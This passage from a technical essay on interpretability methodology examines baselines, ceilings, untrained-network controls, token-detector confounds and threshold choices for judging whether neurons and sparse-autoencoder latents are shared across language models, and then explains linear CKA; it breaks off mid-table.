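The rotated baseline works well when a signal affects a whole layer. Suppose position in the text affects every neuron, so that any two neurons, in the same model or in different ones, have a correlation of 0.3. If the weights in a mix of neurons happen to lean toward one sign, the mix averages out the neurons' separate fluctuations and keeps the common signal. The best of 4,096 such mixes, one for each neuron in a layer of GPT-2 medium, would have a correlation of about 0.5 with a neuron in the other model. The excess correlation would be about −0.2, so the shared signal would not count as a shared neuron.

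At the other extreme, a neuron may have an exact copy in the other model and no relation to anything else there. If the layer's neurons are independent and vary equally, the copy is a tiny part of each mix, so even the best mix has a correlation of only about 0.06 with the original neuron. The copy's correlation is 1, so the excess is about 0.94.

Mixing also changes the distribution of activations. A neuron that detects something specific is inactive most of the time and occasionally very active. A sum of thousands of roughly independent neurons roughly follows a bell curve, and this alone limits how high the baseline correlation can be. A unit that is on for 1 token in 1,000 and off for the rest cannot have a correlation above 0.11 with a bell-curve signal, even if the signal peaks on exactly the right tokens. For a unit that is on for 1 token in 10, the limit is 0.58.

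Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons were the ones with rare, strong activity. Their activations had very high skew (lopsidedness) and kurtosis (the weight of extreme values), while most other neurons had the values of a bell curve. They inferred that universal neurons each respond to one specific feature. That is plausible, but the score itself may produce part of the pattern. Subtracting the baseline barely lowers the score of a neuron that rarely fires, but can considerably lower the score of one that is broadly active. If both have a best correlation of 0.6, the rarely firing neuron could pass the cut-off while the broadly active one fails.

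The high correlations are still real, because two neurons that each fire on 1 token in 1,000 have a correlation near zero if they fire on different tokens. To check this, a researcher can leave the second model's neurons intact and compare their activations on each document with the first model's activations on a different document. This preserves the rare, strong activations. With 100 million tokens, this baseline would be close to zero except for neurons that fire extremely rarely.

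Comparing against a rotated layer or exchanged documents can't filter out neurons that detect the same word. The most common universal neurons were unigram neurons, which fire when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. They were mostly in the first two layers. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a universal neuron that responded most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens beginning with it. Other universal neurons responded to the previous token or to the position in the text, but many responded to grammar or topics, such as places in Canada or Japan.

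### A ceiling does not replace a baseline

Wang and colleagues found a mean best correlation of 0.74 between SAE latents in Pythia and Mamba, and compared it with two ceilings. The mean was 0.76 when they replaced Mamba with a Pythia model trained from a different seed, and 0.81 when they compared two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model. Most of the shortfall from 1 therefore comes from SAE training. A different model seed lowers the mean by another 0.05, and a different architecture lowers it by 0.02 more.

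They also compared the scores latent by latent, because complex features tend to have lower correlations in every comparison. Subtracting a latent's best correlation in the second Pythia model from its best correlation in Mamba should cancel much of this effect. About 90% of the differences lay between −0.22 and 0.14, and more than 60% were close to zero. The comparison slightly favours Mamba, whose 24 layers offer twice as many candidate latents as Pythia's 12.

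The ceilings show that changing the architecture makes little difference. They do not show what score the shared text would produce on its own. One way to take both limits into account is to calculate how far the score has risen from the baseline towards the ceiling:

(score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

With a baseline of zero, 0.74 is 91% of the way to 0.81. If shared text alone produced a mean of 0.6, and we used that as the baseline, 0.74 would be 67% of the way. With a baseline of 0.7, it would be only 36% of the way.

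Wang and colleagues report only one baseline, a comparison between the two models' neurons, which showed almost no similarity. This baseline replaces latents with neurons but keeps whatever the two networks have in common. It shows that latents match better than neurons do, but not how well latents would match if the networks had learned nothing in common.

### Untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability researchers should do a similar check by running their whole analysis on a system known to lack the mechanism they are looking for, to see whether the analysis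 still produces an explanation. Correcting for many tests is easier than dealing with effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a randomised network.

The paper proposes a test like a permutation test, but with randomised networks of the same architecture in place of shuffled inputs. The researcher chooses a statistic T that measures how well the explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe, and repeats the whole analysis on every randomised network. The p-value depends on how many randomised networks have a T at least as high as the trained network's.

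Twenty randomised networks are enough for a p-value just below 0.05. Researchers can also build the baseline by randomising a single block instead of all the weights, rotating the activations or using a partly trained checkpoint, and each choice tests a different null hypothesis.

The paper applies the test to linear probes, using 100 randomised networks. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, did better than guessing at predicting whether a film review was positive, but none did significantly better than probes on randomised copies of BERT. When the task was predicting parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly beat those on the randomised copies. Layers that fail this test can still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start of the network, and survives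 a pass through random layers.

A third experiment kept the embeddings and randomised everything after them. Linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, and the last randomised layer accounted for about 38%. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the end of the network their advantage over the randomised layers was about 25 standard deviations. Training the layers clearly added something, but anyone comparing them only with random guessing would have credited them with everything the embeddings already held.

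The same problem affects SAE latents. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, the same models before training, and copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. A language model wrote a description of each latent and used it to judge which marked tokens activated the latent.

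In many settings, trained and random models had similar interpretability scores, especially among the larger models. Heap and colleagues also ran the trained models with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding, so a repeated token got a different vector each time. The scores then fell almost to chance. Latents were therefore far more interpretable in random models given real text than in trained models given random input.

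A simple model may explain why. In it, an activation vector x is a sum of a few active features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and z holds their strengths. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but not the strengths. If SAEs recovered z from two networks with different random matrices, their latents would be perfectly correlated even though neither network had learned anything. Real networks also contain nonlinear functions, which this model leaves out. Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random networks can preserve sparse structure or even add to it, but they do not claim to know which effect explains their main result.

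Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated trained models from random ones, the entropy of each latent's activity over different tokens. This entropy is zero if the latent fires on a single token and rises as its activity spreads over more of them. It increased with depth in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features, but stayed low in random models. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may well capture more from trained transformers, and conclude only that high average interpretability scores cannot show this.

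They did not match latents between networks, so we cannot infer from their results how high an untrained baseline would be for the comparison between Pythia and Mamba. To find out, a researcher could use the mean best correlation as T, initialise new pairs of untrained networks, train SAEs on both networks in each pair and repeat the full search. This would take much more compute than comparing neurons, which only requires running the untrained networks on the text, because every randomised network needs its own SAEs.

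The result would also depend on which weights the researcher randomises. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the later layers tests whether what those layers learned contributes to the match. Randomising the embeddings as well tests whether anything learned contributes. Matching a trained network against an untrained one instead tests which of the trained network's features are available in the other without training.

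### Random parts inside the autoencoder

An SAE can also produce convincing latents without learning much. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and held parts of the SAE at or near random values. One version fixed the decoder directions, and another fixed the encoder weights, which determine when a latent fires. A third, "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

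On a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, these SAEs came close to fully trained ones:

| Test | Best result with random parts | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from a single latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact about a subject while leaving others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These scores come from more than one SAE. For one widely used SAE design, the fixed decoder scored 0.69 at predicting concepts but only 0.55 at changing facts, while the soft-frozen version scored 0.66 and 0.73. Across several designs, layers and models, fully trained SAEs were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on predicting concepts and 20 of 30 on changing facts. They reconstructed the activations better in all 30.

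The soft-frozen directions are also not purely random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 purely random directions would reach a cosine of only about 0.1 with that feature. Training could therefore turn these latents a long way towards real features. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowers the maximum cosine with a perpendicular feature to 0.31. The score for changing facts fell only to 0.68, so freedom to move does not explain all of the latents' success. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

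If a language model describes two highly correlated latents as "legal terms", the shared description adds little evidence that they match, because descriptions of latents from SAEs with random parts are nearly as accurate. A more useful check would be to repeat the search with partly frozen SAEs on both networks. If the correlations hardly fell, the learned decoder directions could not be what made the latents match.

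Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all among the most frequent, while explaining 71% of the variance. If SAEs on language models behave similarly, two of them may agree largely because both have learned the most common features of the text, which are often individual words.

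### Detectors of single words

The matches between Pythia and Mamba fit this pattern, since most pairs with correlations near 1 detected particular tokens. Wang and colleagues found that more complex pairs mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and that pairs below about 0.2 were usually impossible to interpret. Latents that GPT-4o rated as simpler also tended to have higher correlations.

More than 30% of Pythia's latents had a correlation above 0.95 with a latent in Mamba. The overall mean was 0.74, so the rest can have averaged at most about 0.65. Wang and colleagues point out that two latents may respond to the same theme but react most strongly to different examples, which lowers their correlation. The lower average therefore does not necessarily mean that the complex features differ more.

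Word detectors are common in SAEs generally. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) estimates that 35–45% of the latents in a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common single tokens. Almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. The paper attributes this to the training data, in which some short sequences occur millions of times more often than others, and to the model's activations, which depend heavily on the last few tokens even in later layers. An SAE can therefore greatly reduce its error by memorising frequent words.

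A baseline for word detection needs only a lookup table. The researcher uses half of the documents to calculate a unit's average activation on each token in the vocabulary. In the other half, the table predicts the unit's activation from the current token alone, ignoring the context. Let R² be the share of a unit's variance that the token explains, with Rᵤ² for the unit in one network and Rᵥ² for its partner. If the averages are accurate, the correlation between the two units splits exactly into two parts:

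r = Rᵤ Rᵥ · r(token) + √((1 − Rᵤ²)(1 − Rᵥ²)) · r(context)

Here r(token) is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, and r(context) is the correlation between what remains after subtracting them. The second correlation measures whether the units vary together across occurrences of the same word.

Suppose that the token explains 90% of the variance in both units and that their predictions agree perfectly. Their correlation is then 0.9 even if they have nothing else in common. A correlation of 0.74 can likewise have very different causes:

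| Variance explained by the token in both units | Correlation from the token alone | Correlation in context needed to reach 0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.13 |

The units in the first row respond to context in much the same way, while those in the last row do little more than detect the same words. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar measure of explained variance to sort universal neurons into families, but did not use it as a baseline for the matches.

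Dooms and Wilhelm built a lookup table into the SAE. The table adds a learned vector for the current token to the reconstruction, so the latents no longer have to encode the token itself. In the resulting SAEs, fewer than 5% of the latents responded strongly to any single token shown without context. Training such SAEs on two networks and matching their latents would focus the comparison on context from the start.

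A table for single tokens misses units that respond to the previous token or to a set phrase. One can extend it to pairs and triples of tokens, but most long sequences are too rare to give reliable averages. Experiments that change the text can reveal more. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined latents that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They took a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each latent and inserted them into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the supposed reasoning latents.

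They then asked a language model to find counterexamples for latents that had passed this test. The model wrote texts that contained no reasoning but still activated the latents, and it paraphrased real reasoning so that the latents no longer activated. No latent met all the criteria for a reasoning feature.

Ma and colleagues' partial explanation is the penalty that keeps SAE latents sparse. Suppose reasoning text always contains a cue of strength 1, such as the word "wait", and the rest of the reasoning also has a total strength of 1 but is spread over 100 perpendicular directions, with about 0.1 in each. A penalty that reduces every coefficient by 0.3, and sets any smaller than that to zero, leaves the cue at 0.7 and removes almost everything else. Two SAEs being compared could both lose the same information and agree on the cue.

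### What shared word detectors can support

A comma detector that appears in two networks is still a shared feature. Heap and colleagues similarly note that random networks arguably perform a basic computation by preserving the structure of their input. An SAE that finds this structure may be describing the network correctly.

Word detectors can also reflect learning. The embeddings already identify the current token, yet networks trained from different seeds all have neurons that respond to particular words. Some of these neurons distinguish a whole word from the same letters at the start or in the middle of a longer word. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the neurons add information that the embeddings lack. An untrained baseline could show which of these detectors are similar because of training.

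The correlational match supports only the narrower claim that both networks have a unit that responds to a certain word. This can help someone trace that word through both models. But the match is weak evidence that the networks share more abstract features, because word detectors would match well even if the abstract features did not. The 0.74 correlation for Pythia and Mamba is an average over both kinds of feature, so we can't take it as the expected correlation for a latent that responds to deception or harmful requests.

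Studies could avoid this problem by reporting scores separately for latents that depend heavily on the current token and those that do not. This matters most when a latent's label sounds abstract. For example, two "reasoning" latents that both respond to the word "wait" could have a correlation near 1, but a monitor built on either would miss reasoning that does not use that word.

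## Thresholds and the share of features counted as common

To work out how many features two networks have in common, researchers count the units whose match scores above a cut-off. An average, such as the 0.74 that Wang and colleagues found, does not give this number. Counting reduces a continuous range of scores to a single figure, such as "30% of features are shared", which can depend as much on the cut-off as on the networks.

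### How a cut-off produces a percentage

Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15. A cut-off of 0.7 is two-thirds of a standard deviation above the mean, so 25% of the scores exceed it. A researcher who chose 0.5 would report 75% for the same networks. Near 0.7, raising the cut-off by 0.01 lowers the share by about 2 percentage points.

| Invented scores | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
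|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wide peak at 0.6 (standard deviation 0.15) | 75% | 50% | 25% | 9% |
| One narrow peak at 0.65 (standard deviation 0.05) | 99.9% | 84% | 16% | 0.1% |
| Equal narrow peaks at 0.3 and 0.9 (standard deviation 0.05 each) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 49% |

The networks in the second row look more alike than those in the first at a cut-off of 0.6, but less alike at 0.7. The scores in the third row have the same average as those in the first, but the cut-off hardly matters for them because almost no unit scores between the two peaks. The shape of the distribution is therefore important when there is no principled threshold, as Gurnee and colleagues conceded was the case in their own study.

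### SAEs that differ only in their seed

The 30% figure comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026; preprint 2025). They compared SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model, with the same text in the same order. The SAEs differed only in the seed for their starting weights, so the model could not have caused any disagreement between them.

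Most of these were TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest latent activations on each input and set the rest to zero, instead of penalising total activity. The main pair had 32,768 latents each and were trained on the output of a feed-forward block in Pythia-160M over 8 billion tokens. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents one-to-one, once by the cosine between encoder directions and once by the cosine between decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this rule, 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the figure was 30%.

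The cosine similarities of matched pairs had two peaks. Pairs in the upper peak tended to respond to similar text, while pairs in the lower one were mostly unrelated. The average cosine was 0.72 when the encoder and decoder assignments gave a feature the same partner and 0.33 when they gave it different partners.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each new SAE, only about 1% would have remained unmatched, so some latents must recur reliably while others almost never do. The latents that fired most often usually had a match in every SAE, and the rarest usually had none. But there were many exceptions, including unmatched latents that fired more often than the average matched one.

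An unmatched latent can still have a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict with about 87% accuracy which texts would activate it. Its assigned partner, whose average cosine with it was only 0.10, responded to single characters inside longer words. However, for their examples above the 0.7 cut-off, Paulo and Belrose picked pairs in which both latents had accurate descriptions, and below it they picked pairs in which only the first did. This makes 0.7 look like a sharper boundary than it may be.

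Wider SAEs shared a smaller proportion of their latents, as did SAEs that allowed more latents active at once. Longer training raised the share. SAEs trained with a penalty on total activity also agreed more than TopK SAEs, even when similar numbers of latents were active. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, had found that 94% of latents had a match above 0.7 between penalty-trained SAEs of equal size on GPT-2 small. They compared only decoder directions and let several latents share a partner, so the type of SAE may not fully explain the gap between 94% and 42%.

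### When two peaks justify a cut-off

A cut-off is easiest to defend when it lies in a wide, nearly empty gap, because moving it within the gap barely changes the share. Two visible peaks do not guarantee such a gap. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores centred on 0.3 and 0.8. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.1, a cut-off of 0.55 puts fewer than 1% of each on the wrong side. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the combined distribution still has two peaks, but the same cut-off misplaces about 11% of each group.

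EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, explained in an earlier blog post that it chose 0.7 because this cut-off excludes more than 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder assignments disagree. That is a good reason if the main aim is to avoid false matches. But the pairs whose assignments agree have an average cosine of only 0.72, so many of them probably fail the cut-off too.

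The post also reports a share of 53%, compared with 42% in the paper, for SAEs of the same size on the same layer with the same cut-off. Paulo and Belrose do not explain the difference. Even without any cut-off, the encoder and decoder assignments disagreed for more than 30% of latents in SAEs with 131,000 latents, so the choice of 0.7 does not account for all the disagreement.

A researcher can also choose a cut-off by testing how adding each latent affects reconstruction. Leask and colleagues added latents one at a time from a 1,536-latent SAE to a 768-latent SAE trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. A latent that supplies missing information should reduce the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, while one that duplicates an existing latent should increase it, because the SAE then adds the same thing twice. Latents whose best cosine with a latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended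 to reduce the error, and those above 0.7 tended to increase it. For two SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the threshold was about 0.4. A latent with a best cosine of 0.5 would therefore count as new in GPT-2 but as a duplicate in Gemma.

Sometimes the cut-off creates two peaks. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on a middle layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. About 52% of latents were "stable", meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were "unstable", meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

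With a cut-off of 0.7, a latent whose best cosine is always between 0.66 and 0.69 would never count as reappearing, while one whose best cosine is always between 0.71 and 0.74 always would, although the two are almost equally reproducible. Peaks at "almost always" and "almost never" therefore show that latents behave consistently from seed to seed, but they don't show a gap in the cosines at 0.7. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the cut-off, the stable share fell and the unstable share rose for every type of SAE. The ranking of the types did not change, so it is more trustworthy than the percentages.

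### What random directions would score

The formula for the highest cosine expected by chance, √(2 ln M / d), gives at most about 0.16 for 32,768 random directions in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, and 0.08 for 131,072 directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B. Random directions would practically never reach 0.3, let alone 0.7, so this baseline rules out very low cut-offs but doesn't help in choosing between 0.3 and 0.9.

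Real decoder directions are not random, because two SAEs on one layer learn from the same activations. These vary much more along some directions than others, and a latent has to point roughly where they vary to improve the reconstruction. If the directions were scattered at random within only 100 of the 768 dimensions, the best chance cosine could reach 0.46. Similarly, if a component common to all the directions made up half of each one's squared length, any two latents would have a cosine of about 0.5. Effects like these may be why even the pairs with conflicting assignments in Paulo and Belrose's study had an average cosine of 0.33, twice the random maximum.

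Gerasimov and colleagues used a more realistic baseline by training SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Most latents in these SAEs were unstable over a wide range of cut-offs, whereas SAEs on the trained model kept a large group of stable latents. The stability of that group therefore depends on what GPT-2 learned.

The SAEs' starting weights can also produce agreement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the company's public collection, started from the same seed. If training leaves some of the starting directions partly intact, two such SAEs can match for a reason unrelated to the model.

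### Feature splitting

A broad latent in a small SAE often becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, split into three that responded to letters, digits and encoded plain text respectively. One-to-one matching can pair the broad latent with only one of these, so it counts the other two as missing from the small SAE, even though that SAE also detects base64.

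Even the one available match may fall below the cut-off. If the three narrow directions are perpendicular and the broad direction is their average, the broad direction has a cosine of 1/√3, or 0.58, with each narrow one. Suppose also that the broad latent fires on rare tokens, each narrow latent fires on a different third of those tokens, and every latent fires with constant strength. The correlation between the broad latent's activations and those of each narrow latent is then also about 0.58. At a cut-off of 0.7, none of these latents would count as shared, although the three narrow ones together fire on the same tokens as the broad one.

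Latents can also combine. Leask and colleagues give the example of a small SAE with three latents for colours and three for shapes. A larger SAE may learn nine latents for combinations such as "blue square", because the sparsity penalty is lower with one active latent than with two. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and contribute equally, each combination has a cosine of 0.71 with its colour and with its shape. With best-partner matching, every latent has a match at a cut-off of 0.7, but none does at 0.75. One-to-one matching can pair at most six of the nine combinations at any cut-off.

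One-to-one counts can therefore understate how much two SAEs agree. Leask and colleagues dealt with this by linking all latents with a cosine above the cut-off and exchanging whole linked groups between SAEs. But splitting did not explain every missing match. In the SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the smaller SAE, and adding all the latents below the cut-off to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of these latents responded to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine with its nearest neighbours was only about 0.3.

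SAEs of the same size can also divide the same information differently. Suppose that one SAE has latents along the three axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has latents along these directions:

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

The vectors within each set are perpendicular to one another, and both sets span the same space, but no cosine between a vector in one set and a vector in the other exceeds 0.67. With a cut-off of 0.7, no features would count as common.

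Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents in GPT-2 rarely reappeared individually from seed to seed, but the subspaces they spanned were similar. The researchers then built artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, while latents for the 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. This shows that crowding features into a small subspace is enough to make latents unstable, though the researchers do not claim that it explains every unstable latent in a language model.

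### The type of SAE and the amount of data

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2. JumpReLU SAEs, which appear in the table below, learn a separate activation threshold for each latent.

| Type of SAE | Average active latents | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total activity | 62 | 81% | 0.3% | 83% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62% | 3% | 88% |
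| TopK | 64 | 52% | 10% | 89% |

The most reproducible type of SAE gave the least accurate reconstruction, so a high share of common features does not by itself make an SAE better. Removing unstable latents also did little harm. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because the unstable ones were less active, and this still reduced reconstruction accuracy much less than removing the stable ones did. Many of the unstable latents responded to fragments of words.

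The effect of width was less consistent than in Paulo and Belrose's study. Increasing the width from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raised the unstable share from 6% to 47% in one layer of Pythia-160M but lowered it from 14% to 5% in an earlier layer. Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but in GPT-2 it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Training an SAE on less data can sharply lower reproducibility while leaving reconstruction almost unchanged. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The results below are for Gemma 2 2B and BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs.

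| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder assignments agree | Both cosines also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

The share of features reported as common in the first row could be 67% or 2%, depending on the rule. The larger figure may be misleading. Ghosh and colleagues list three matched pairs from another type of SAE, and in two of them the latent has the same index number in both SAEs. That would be extremely unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. In one of these two pairs, the first latent responded to the word "average" and the second to mathematical formatting, and their average cosine was below 0.2. The assignments may have agreed only because both latents kept a trace of the same starting direction.

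A percentage also depends on which latents the researcher includes in the total. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of latents common to three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty eliminated most latents, and the percentages count only those left. In one setting, 1,699 latents remained, compared with 16,384 without the penalty. The number of shared latents therefore rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller relative increase than in the percentage.

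*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs can be highly consistent. It reports an average instead of a share, with a mean matched cosine of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language models. The mean does not depend on a cut-off, but a high mean is compatible with a low share. If every latent scored 0.80, all would count as shared at a cut-off of 0.7 and none at 0.85.

### What this means for comparing two models

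If two SAEs trained on one model share 42% of their latents, SAEs trained separately on two identical copies of that model should also share about 42%. A result of 40% for two different models would therefore be close to the highest share this method could be expected to find, and would not show that 60% of their features differ.

The ceiling must use the same score and cut-off as the comparison between models. Paulo and Belrose's 42% is based on cosines between directions, which have no meaning across two models without a common coordinate system. A study that matches latents by correlation therefore needs a ceiling based on correlations between SAEs on one model, which Wang and colleagues measured for Pythia. Several SAEs per model are better than two, because the share can vary from one pair of seeds to another.

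Another option is to compare only latents that recur across SAE training seeds within each model. If such a latent has no match in the other model, the mismatch is less likely to be an accident of SAE training. But this would leave out many rare latents.

A latent can recur across seeds without corresponding to a real feature. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data with 512 known features. Latents that were more alike across two SAEs tended to be closer to a true feature, with a correlation of 0.625. But in some runs, about 15 latents per SAE closely matched a latent in the other SAE without resembling any true feature. These latents were rarely active, so filtering out latents below a minimum firing rate might have removed them.

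### Reporting a share

The most useful remedy is to publish the whole distribution of scores, so that readers can see whether it has a gap and apply their own cut-off. If there is room for only a few numbers, a researcher can give shares at several cut-offs. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physical equations, reports shares at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, along with the mean and median.

Fixing the main cut-off before seeing the results prevents a researcher from picking the one that gives the most impressive result. Li did this for a test of matched ablations and also reported the pass rates at two other bounds. If there is no obvious value to fix, the researcher can choose a cut-off on one pair of SAEs and apply it unchanged to the other pairs.

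A baseline and a ceiling help to interpret the share of features counted as common, just as they help to interpret an average score. For example, two models might share 25% of their latents at the chosen cut-off, while untrained copies share 5% (the baseline) and two SAEs on one model share 42% (the ceiling). The models' share is then 54% of the way from the baseline to the ceiling. This does not mean that the models share 54% of their features, because SAEs may recover some kinds of feature more reliably than others. Repeating the calculation at other cut-offs shows whether the conclusion depends on the one chosen.

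The matching rule should also be reported with the percentage. In a test on images of handwritten digits, Jedryszek and Crook found that 48% of latents had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with some latent in another SAE. When they also required the encoder and decoder assignments to agree and both cosines to exceed 0.7, the share in the same SAEs fell to 1.7%.

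## Comparing whole layers with CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole layers and gives a single number from 0 to 1. Unlike counting shared features, it doesn't require a cut-off or a rule for pairing units. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proposed CKA for comparing neural networks, and many researchers have since used it. But wide layers can score highly by chance, and a few high-variance directions can determine almost the whole score.

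### How linear CKA works

The usual version, linear CKA, starts from the two layers' representation matrices, X and Y, for the same n inputs.

1. Subtract each unit's mean from its column.
2. In each layer, take the dot product of every input's row with every input's row, including its own. This gives two n × n tables, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. An entry is positive if two inputs differ from the average in similar ways, and negative if they differ in opposite ways.
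3. Multiply the corresponding entries of K and L, and add up the products.
4. Divide by the overall size of the two tables:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ² )

CKA is therefore the cosine similarity between the two tables. For example, suppose two networks see four photographs, which show a cat by day, a cat by night, a car by day and a car by night. Network A has one unit, which is 1 for cats and −1 for cars. Network B has the same unit and a second one, which is 1 by day and −1 by night. In A's table, every entry is 1 or −1. In B's table, a photograph has a score of 2 with itself, 0 with the two photographs that share one property with it, and −2 with the one that shares neither. The products of matching entries add up to 16, and the squared entries add up to 16 for A and 32 for B. CKA is 16/√(16 × 32), or 0.71.

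The sum in step 3 also equals the sum of the squared dot products over all pairs of units, one from each layer. If each layer has only one unit, CKA is the square of the correlation between the two units, so a correlation of 0.7 gives a CKA of 0.49. With more units, the sum doesn't show which pairs contributed to it.

Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. For each layer in one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. Linear CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and at most 15.1% for the measures based on canonical correlation, which looks for the most highly correlated directions in two layers. This is good evidence that CKA can rank layers by similarity, but it doesn't show what score would mean that two layers share most of their features.

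### Strong directions dominate the score

Rotating a layer does not change its CKA with any other layer. If Q is a rotation, then (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so the table K stays the same. Multiplying the whole layer by a constant multiplies K by a constant, which cancels in step 4. CKA therefore suits the residual stream of a transformer, whose coordinates are arbitrary. CKA does change if individual units are scaled by different amounts, because that alters how much each direction varies.

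To see how much the variation matters, we can describe each layer by its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which its activations vary most, second most and so on. Let λᵢ be the variance along component i of the first layer, μⱼ the variance along component j of the second, and rᵢⱼ the correlation between the inputs' positions on the two. Kornblith and colleagues show that

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ rᵢⱼ² / √( Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ² )

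Suppose each layer has one direction with a variance of 100 and 99 directions with a variance of 1. The strong direction is the same in both layers, and the other 99 are unrelated between the layers. CKA is then 10,000/10,099, or 0.99, although the layers share only one of their 100 directions and that direction accounts for about half of each layer's total variance.

Kornblith and colleagues give reasons for this weighting. They found that networks trained from different seeds had similar large components, and they argue that distances between inputs, which depend mostly on those components, are meaningful. But in the last hidden layer of their classifiers, the shared part covered only about 10 of the 64 dimensions. The classifiers sorted images into 10 classes, so the layers may have had little in common beyond what they needed to tell the classes apart.

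### Deleting a feature hardly changes CKA

Suppose a layer has 100 perpendicular directions of equal variance, each representing one feature, and a second layer is an exact copy with one direction deleted. The numerator is proportional to 99 and the denominator to √(100 × 99), so CKA is √0.99, or about 0.995.

| Directions deleted out of 100 | CKA with the original layer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 |
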